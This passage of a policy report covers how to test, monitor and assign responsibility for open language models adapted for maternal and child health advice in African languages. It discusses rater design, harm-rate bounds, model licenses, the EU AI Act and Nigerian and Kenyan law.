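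The tester then needs a correct answer to each question, preferably from national guidelines, as in the Hausa study by Oladimeji and colleagues. Gathering reputable sources isn't enough, because they can disagree. Ren found 16 conflicts in MAM-AI's collection. For example, one source recommends repeating emergency contraception if the patient vomits within two hours of taking it, while another recommends this within three. An LLM judge also needs the guidelines. MATRI's judge at first marked India-specific advice as wrong, and its verdicts matched the experts' only 68.3% of the time. Agreement improved substantially once the judge was given the relevant passages and instructed to check the answer against them.

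Evaluators should also put the same questions to the base model. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) did this for HelpMum's models, and only that comparison revealed that tuning had made the vaccination model worse.

The raters should be local and, as in HelpMum's study, not know which model wrote each answer. Before they start, they also need to agree on a definition of harm, including whether an unintelligible reply to an emergency counts, since the Hausa raters disagreed on this. At Noora, two clinicians labeled each message separately, using the same patient information that the software had. They agreed on 83% of the messages (a kappa of 0.63). Noora used the senior clinician's label for the rest, which is quick but makes the test depend partly on one person's judgment.

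### How many clean answers are enough

Suppose raters find no harmful answer in a test. If the true rate of harm is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent answers are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well for large $n$ but is a little too high for small tests. For 12 answers it gives 25%, while the exact bound is 22%.

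| Answers tested, none harmful | Harm rate could still be | Harmful answers a day, at 15,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 3,300 |
| 100 | 3% | 440 |
| 300 | 1% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 |

If the model answers only 70% of the questions, as in PROMPTS, a 1% rate would mean 105 harmful answers a day instead of 150. These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. But finding no harmful answers in a test of 12 questions, the number in the Hausa study, would give almost no reassurance for a service of this size.

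The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample of what users ask. Ten rewordings of one malaria question provide much less information than ten unrelated questions. It also assumes that the raters notice every harmful answer. If they catch only half, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 2% even after 300 clean results. A single harmful answer among the 300 raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

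An overall rate can also hide poor results in emergencies. If 7% of messages are urgent, a random sample of 300 contains about 21 urgent ones. A system that handles all 21 correctly could still fail in 13% of emergencies. MATRI's perfect score on 45 immediate emergencies in English is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 6%, and those messages came from profiles, not patients.

### Using scarce clinicians well

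Having two doctors grade each of 300 answers from an adapted model and 300 from its base takes 1,200 gradings. At the $9.17 per grading that Rutunda and colleagues paid senior doctors, this would cost about $11,000 per language. A large service could afford that, though perhaps a small clinic could not.

Finding the doctors may be harder than paying them. Noora's dataset has only 769 messages because its clinicians have little time, and its agreements with government partners forbid sending patient data to commercial labeling companies. A Hausa service needs people who know both medicine and Hausa. Williams and colleagues describe expert grading as costly, inconsistent and hard to scale, but LLM judges are a poor substitute in African languages.

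Reviewers can save time by grading only some answers more than once. Three experts reviewed MATRI's 59 answers, with 18 answers going to all three, 25 to two and 16 to one. This took 120 gradings instead of 177 and still showed how often the experts agreed. Another option is to have fluent speakers check answers against a list of required points from the guidelines, which worked fairly well in the Hausa study. Clinicians would then review only emergencies and disputes.

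If 7% of messages are urgent, a tester sampling at random would need to read about 4,300 to find 300 urgent ones. Taking 300 messages from the urgent queue is much faster and shows how well the service handles the cases it flags, but it leaves out the emergencies the software missed.

Missed emergencies are among the 93% of messages that PROMPTS doesn't flag. If one in 500 of these messages were an emergency, PROMPTS would miss about 28 a day, yet a nurse who read 300 of them at random would have a 55% chance of finding none. She would probably find more by reading unflagged messages that mention a danger sign. For India, Noora's clinicians have compiled a suitable list of 745 ways patients describe 184 symptoms. The nurse would still need to read a small random sample to catch descriptions that aren't on the list.

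Developers can also create test emergencies. In *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare*, Zhao and Samey spent around $50 using Gemini to write about 13,000 messages for MomConnect, a South African government service. They based the style on some 4,000 real messages, then tuned Gemma 2 2B to match messages with danger signs such as "Bad headache that won't go away". The tuned model outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo but not GPT-4o. The synthetic messages were mostly clear-cut, and several of the model's mistakes were on ambiguous ones that would require a help-desk worker's judgment. Clinicians' time is therefore better spent labeling ambiguous messages than obvious ones.

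### Piloting, monitoring and retesting

A supervised pilot can follow Noora's arrangement, in which nurses review what the software flags and make the final decision. In a new language, the model could draft answers for a nurse to correct and send. If 25,000 mothers in Kano wrote as often as the roughly 700,000 people who use PROMPTS each year, they would send about 540 questions a day. At two minutes each, reading them all would take 18 hours of nurses' time, or two to three shifts. Having nurses read every question would be practical for a first group of users but not for the whole Kenyan service.

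Monitoring continues after the model starts answering on its own. MATRI's team reviews a week's conversations at a time, looking for missed emergencies, needless escalation, wrong calculations and failed document searches. They use the reviews to find problems, not to estimate an error rate, because clinicians haven't confirmed the labels.

Nurses' corrections are also an imperfect measure. Since June 2026, Noora's new system has flagged 28,535 of 152,421 messages, and nurses have marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms. In the test with clinicians' labels, 38% of flags were false alarms. The test messages may have been harder, but busy nurses may also leave many false alarms uncorrected. If they also overlook missed emergencies, the lack of an increase in reported misses is weaker evidence that actual misses haven't increased.

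Every update needs another test. Jacaranda's earlier UlizaLlama used Llama 2, UlizaMama uses Llama 3, and MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*, an undated competition entry, describes the service as "Gemma-based". Llama and Gemma differ greatly in how they handle African languages and respond to fine-tuning, so a good result for one doesn't mean the other will do well.

Retesting triage by running the new system on all 427 test messages costs about 40 US cents at Noora's published price, not counting translation. The labels already exist, so software can do the grading. Jagga and colleagues still found full evaluations laborious, because several teams had to coordinate before every change to the old prompt.

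Their clinicians have since added 48 rules without rerunning the evaluation. This is reasonable for a rule that only flags more cases as emergencies, since it can't make the system miss one it used to catch. It can still cause false alarms, as when a rule about prolonged bleeding after birth wrongly flagged a woman a month after her cesarean. A new model, prompt or translator could change any result, so each requires rerunning the full evaluation in every language the service offers.

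## Who is responsible for an adapted model

Companies that release open models accept almost no responsibility for what happens after someone adapts them. Their licenses put the risk on whoever uses the model. In health care, that may be a startup or a clinic with little money for testing.

In an invented case, a four-person startup in Kano uses $200,000 from a foundation to fine-tune an open model on Hausa health questions with LoRA. A network of 12 clinics in northern Nigeria offers the model to parents on WhatsApp after a manager tries 20 questions in English and likes the answers. A mother writes in Hausa that her three-year-old has tested positive for malaria and asks what to give him. The model recommends chloroquine, against Nigeria's guidelines, although it recommends the right drugs when asked in English. She buys chloroquine at a shop, and three days later the boy is in the hospital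 with severe malaria.

### What each party could have done

| | Could know | Controls | Could afford to test | Has formally accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | How the original model answers in Hausa | The original training and the license | Many languages | Almost nothing |
| Startup | What data it used and what changed | The adapted model and its model card | A few hundred answers | The base model's license |
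| Clinic network | Its patients, the guidelines and any complaints | The launch, nurses' review and the off switch | A small test | The license, and the care of its patients |
| Foundation | Whatever it asks for | The conditions of the grant | A full validation | Whatever the grant agreement states |
| Regulator | Whatever others must report | Approval and penalties | Spot checks | Its duties under the law |

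This error would have been easy to find. If the model recommended chloroquine in a fifth of its Hausa answers about malaria treatment, asking 12 such questions would have had a 93% chance of exposing the error. A Hausa speaker with the national guidelines could have graded the answers in an afternoon. Neither the startup nor the clinic network ran this test, though both could have.

Finding an error that occurs once in 500 answers would require grading well over 1,000 answers, which only the foundation and the base developer could easily afford.

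The base developer could have tested its original model in Hausa before releasing it, but the startup's version didn't exist yet, and fine-tuning can change a model's safety in ways that are hard to predict. The clinic network knew the least about the model but was the only party that could have had a nurse read the answer before the mother did. The foundation had asked the startup for monthly user numbers but never for error rates. The regulator didn't know the service existed.

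### How licenses pass on the risk

The terms the startup has agreed to depend on the model it started from. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) provides the model "as is" and makes the user "solely responsible" for deciding whether it is suitable. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which cover the Gemma models before Gemma 4, have nearly the same wording. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) cover MedGemma, the medical version of Gemma, and add several conditions.

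| Base model | Who bears the risk of use | Must the adapter cover the developer's legal losses? | Conditions on health use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | The user | Yes, for any outside claim over its use or distribution | No unlicensed medical practice |
| Gemma 3 and earlier | The user | No such clause | No unlicensed medical practice |
| Gemma 4 and Aya 101 (Apache 2.0) | The user | Only if the adapter offers its own warranty | None |
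| MedGemma | The user | Yes, including for injury to any person | Seek health approval where required |

The third column concerns indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. If the mother sued Meta over a model built on Llama 3.2, the startup would owe Meta whatever the case cost it, although a four-person startup could pay only what it owns. MedGemma's terms go further and explicitly include injury, so the model Google designed for medicine exposes a small developer to more legal risk than the general Gemma models do.

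MedGemma's terms also forbid any use that could lead a health authority to treat Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device. If Google reasonably concludes that an authority may do so, it can end the agreement, and the startup must then delete every copy of the model. So a regulator that tried to hold Google responsible could cause the service to close. Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", though it has no obvious way to restrict a copy on an offline laptop.

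The mother has not agreed to any of these documents, so they don't bind her. Google's terms limit its liability to "you", the licensee, and only as far as the law allows. She could still argue in court that Google or Meta was negligent, but suing the clinic network would be much easier than pursuing a company on another continent and proving that the fault lay in the original model.

Google's terms make "you and your users" solely responsible for a Gemma model's outputs and what anyone does with them. "Users" may mean only the people who run the software, but read literally, it also includes a parent who asks a question on WhatsApp. That parent is the person least able to tell that the answer is wrong.

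The use policies offer her little protection. Meta's policy for Llama 3 bars "unauthorized or unlicensed practice" of medicine, and Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* has a similar rule. A licensed clinic network probably doesn't break either rule by running a chatbot, however bad its advice is. Gemma 4 has no such rule. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the move to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license, so that developers would no longer face "prescriptive terms of service".

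The Gemma 3 and MedGemma licenses require anyone who passes on a derivative to include the license terms and mark the files they changed, but nothing requires them to state which languages anyone has tested.

### What the model cards disclose

Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* gives a clinic manager several reasons not to launch the model. Google doesn't intend the model's outputs to "directly inform" diagnosis or treatment, and it makes developers responsible for validating the model for their own use. The card also says that Google hasn't evaluated MedGemma in conversations of more than one turn, which is how a worried parent is likely to use it.

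Google's safety tests used mainly English prompts and covered child safety, offensive content, bias and "general medical harms". The model card reports safe results for the first three but gives no separate result for medical harms.

The only African test on MedGemma's model card has 25 questions from AfriMed-QA, a set of medical questions in English. MedGemma 4B answered 13 correctly (52%), and the general Gemma model of the same size answered 12 (48%). The card advises developers to validate on data that represents their setting, and its examples include age, sex, condition and imaging device but not language.

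Google's developer guide adds that adapting MedGemma through its prompt requires "the same level of validation" as any other adaptation. A manager at the clinic network who rewrites the prompt to make the chatbot friendlier is therefore also adapting the model. The division of labor is the same for the newer version, MedGemma 1.5. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) presents these models as starting points for developers to evaluate and adapt.

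Meta is similarly frank about Llama 2 and Llama 3, which it trained mainly on English and doesn't expect to perform as well in other languages. A developer can fairly argue that it gave a clear warning, but the startup couldn't learn from a general warning about other languages that the model recommends chloroquine in Hausa. A company that had run the test could have told the startup.

Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya 101* covers 101 languages, including Hausa, which it classes as low-resource. It refers readers to a paper for the lab's own safety work and expresses the hope that releasing the model will make "community-based redteaming efforts possible". Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults.

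Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a project by seven volunteers who read the card as explicitly leaving this work to the community. They tested Tiny Aya, a newer and smaller model, on harmful requests that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. The untuned model refused only 66% of the requests and gave confused answers to about 30%. A test that sorted answers only into safe and unsafe would have counted both as safe and rated the model 96% safe.

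The volunteers produced this useful finding with little computing power and alongside other commitments. But relying on volunteers has a weakness, because they test the languages they happen to speak. This group had English-Chinese and English-Indonesian tests in progress but none in an African language. Cohere Labs gave them a mentor and free use of its models, so a developer that wants Hausa covered can steer this kind of work.

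Developers who adapt a model can also pass the testing on to the next party, as Jacaranda did with UlizaLlama. If the Kano startup does the same, every party before the clinic network will have told the next one to do the testing.

### The EU rule for modified models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A model's provider is whoever places it on the EU market. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale danger posed by the most advanced models). The Commission's rough indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

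A standard estimate of training computation, in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 7.2 × 10²³, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. The table compares it with African adaptations of models this size, assuming one pass through the data.

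| Adaptation | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning on as much data as N-ATLaS | 392 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.008% |
| Lugha-Llama | 10 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.2% |
| AfriqueLlama | 26 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.5% |
| Needed to reach the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 100% |

To reach the threshold, the startup would have to train on about 13,000 times as much text as Awarri used. Using LoRA would leave it even further below the threshold, because training takes fewer operations per token when most of the model is frozen. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation went into training the original model, the Commission sets the threshold for ordinary models at a third of 10²³ FLOP, which is still more than 1,700 times what the startup would use.

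According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to the guidelines, it has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

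The amount of computation used to adapt a model is a reasonable guide to how much its general abilities have changed, but a poor guide to how much its safety has. Fine-tuning on just 1,000 harmless examples more than doubled the rate at which one small model complied with harmful requests.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't have protected the boy either. The modifier's duties cover only the modification and consist of technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. If the startup released its model under a free and open-source license, it wouldn't need to produce the technical documentation, which is the part that includes test results.

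Under the same exemption, adapters can have less right to information about a model when its license is more permissive. The Commission doesn't count a license as open-source if it restricts use above a certain number of users. Llama 3.2's license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps the clause. Meta therefore can't use the exemption for these models and has to document them for companies that build on them. Google can probably use the exemption for Gemma 4, which has a more permissive license, unless the model counts as a systemic risk.

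*Article 2* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside the EU. Uploading a model to a public site from which Europeans can download it can count as placing it on the EU market if the upload is part of a commercial activity. The Act might therefore cover the startup if it posts its model on Hugging Face, but the threshold would exempt it from the modifier's duties. The Act doesn't apply to the clinic network's answers because they go to parents in Nigeria.

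For a similar service in Europe, the rules on finished systems would matter more than the rules on models. An AI system that is a medical device requiring outside assessment counts as high-risk, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that medical devices remain under these rules after the EU simplified the Act in July 2026. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on August 2, 2028. Under draft guidance, the Commission would treat a system marketed as broadly useful as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider excludes them.

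### WHO guidance and the law in Nigeria and Kenya

In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models in health, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images. Its more than 40 recommendations for governments, companies and health providers are not binding. The WHO recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve such models for health care, as resources permit. It also recommends mandatory independent audits after a large-scale release, with published results broken down by type of user, such as by age, race or disability. Breaking down results by language as well would fit this recommendation and show whether Hausa speakers were getting worse advice than English speakers.

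In Nigeria and Kenya, the binding rules mostly concern data and medical products. Their AI plans are strategies, which can direct public money but give the mother no rights she can enforce.

| Instrument | Binding? | What it means for a service like this one |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023 | Yes | Treats messages about health as sensitive data |
| Nigerian medical device rules, enforced by NAFDAC, the food and drug agency | Yes | Apply if the chatbot counts as a device |
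| Nigeria's national AI strategy, published in draft in 2024 | No | Sets goals for government and industry |
| Kenya Data Protection Act, 2019 | Yes | Treats messages about health as sensitive data |
| Kenya Digital Health Act, 2023 | Yes, though challenged in court | Governs health data and digital health systems |
| Kenyan medical device rules, enforced by the Pharmacy and Poisons Board | Yes | Apply if the chatbot counts as a device |
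| Kenya's AI strategy for 2025–2030 | No | Sets goals for government and industry |

Kenya's High Court struck down the Digital Health Act in July 2024, and the Court of Appeal suspended that ruling two months later. At the end of 2025, neither Kenya nor Nigeria had a general AI law, although Nigeria's parliament was considering a digital economy bill with AI provisions.

Data protection law addresses the misuse of personal data, not unsafe medical advice. The clinic network could tell parents how it uses their messages, store them securely and assess the privacy risks, and its chatbot could still recommend chloroquine. Both data protection acts also restrict significant decisions made by software alone. But the chatbot only gave advice and the mother decided what to buy, so this rule probably wouldn't help her.

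The medical device rules would be more useful, because a regulator that classed the chatbot as a device could ask for evidence that it works before parents used it. A free advice service is less clearly a device than software that reads X-rays, and the startup could try to avoid the question by calling its product "health information". A regulator in Abuja or Nairobi could respond by adopting the EU's draft approach of looking at everything the provider has written about the product.

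The mother could still sue for negligence under the common law that both countries inherited from England. She would need to show that the clinic network failed to take reasonable care and that this harmed her son. Launching in Hausa after testing only in English would be hard to defend. Proving that the boy would have recovered on the right drug could be harder, and she may not have the money for a lawsuit. The WHO guidance discusses funds that compensate injured people without proof of fault, and these would suit her better.

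### Control, benefit or the last decision

People who think responsibility should follow control would blame whoever could have prevented the answer. Here, that is mostly the startup, which chose the data, and the clinic network, which let the model answer without a nurse. This seems broadly fair, and it gives the parties who can fix a problem a reason to do so.

But Meta and Google have little control over the startup's copy because they chose to release the parameters, knowing that people would adapt them for health. Google built MedGemma for that purpose. A rule based only on control would reward a company for releasing its model as early as possible. The companies could also decide whether to test their models in Hausa before release and publish the results. It seems reasonable to hold them responsible for that decision, but not for how the startup's data later changed the model.

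A second view is that those who benefit should bear the cost. The clinic network saves nurses' time, and the grant funds the startup. Google also benefits, but less directly. It reports more than 400 million downloads of Gemma models and over 100,000 variants, and it describes open technology as "good for our company". But neither Google nor Meta earns a license fee from a clinic in Kano.

Who benefits from an adapted model is a poor guide to who is to blame for its mistakes. The foundation gained nothing but still failed to ask about errors. Parents would gain the most if the service worked well, but they are not to blame for its mistakes. Benefit is a better guide to who should fund testing and compensation, because the companies that gain from wide adoption can spread the cost over millions of users.

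The simplest position is that whoever made the last decision to deploy is responsible. This matches the licenses and gives the mother one obvious party to hold responsible. The clinic network saw the finished system, knew its patients and could have waited. No earlier party could make the service safe if the network insisted on launching it without review.

But the last party often knows the least. Suppose the startup had seen chloroquine in its own trial answers and left this off the model card. Putting all the blame on the clinic network would then let the startup benefit from its silence. Blaming whoever acted last would also make the mother responsible, because she decided to buy the drug. That is absurd, since she had no way to check.

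The last-decision rule therefore works best for deciding whom the mother can turn to first. The clinic network should answer to her, regardless of the license terms, because it offered the advice under its own name. It should then be able to recover some of the cost from the startup or the base developer if either withheld something it knew. The current licenses do almost the opposite, since an indemnity requires the small company to cover the large company's costs.

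### Would strict duties stop local developers?

A common objection to heavy duties is that they would most burden the people best placed to build good Hausa models. If Nigeria required a clinical trial before launch, a four-person startup would probably close. Parents in Kano would then take their questions to a general chatbot from an American or Chinese company, which may never have tested its malaria advice in Hausa and isn't backed by a clinic.

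A ban on local systems doesn't create a safe alternative, so that part of the objection is correct. The objection is weaker if it depends on the foreign system being worse. In the small Hausa study by Oladimeji and colleagues, Google's frontier model did far better than the local ones. An untested local model may well be more dangerous than an untested foreign one, so being local can't be a reason to skip the test. Local developers do have access to Hausa-speaking patients and clinicians, which makes testing easier for them than for a company in California.

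The duties also don't have to be heavy. Under one proposal, a university or the health ministry would pay once for a test set that every developer could use, with Hausa questions and required answers drawn from Nigeria's guidelines. Startups wouldn't have to write their own questions, but they would still have to grade the answers, because each model gives different ones. A public test can also leak into training data and make a model look better than it is. MedGemma's card recommends validating on data that isn't public for this reason, so whoever runs the test should keep some questions secret.

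Disclosing untested languages would take almost no effort. The startup's model card could state that nobody had checked its medical answers in Hausa, or that a nurse had checked 12 and found two dangerous. Google's older terms already require adapters to pass on notices with the model, and adapters could pass on a line about tested languages the same way. Parents would never read it, and a hurried manager might not either, but the clinic network could no longer claim ignorance, and a regulator could ask to see the notice.

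Disclosure alone might just move more blame onto the clinic, so the third proposal, funding for validation, matters most. Having doctors grade a few hundred answers from the adapted model and its base would cost around $11,000, or 5.5% of the foundation's $200,000 grant. The foundation could set that money aside from the start and withhold the launch payment until it had seen the Hausa results. A base developer that promotes its model for health care in Africa could also pay for tests in a few of the continent's most widely spoken languages and publish the results, without accepting liability for every adaptation.
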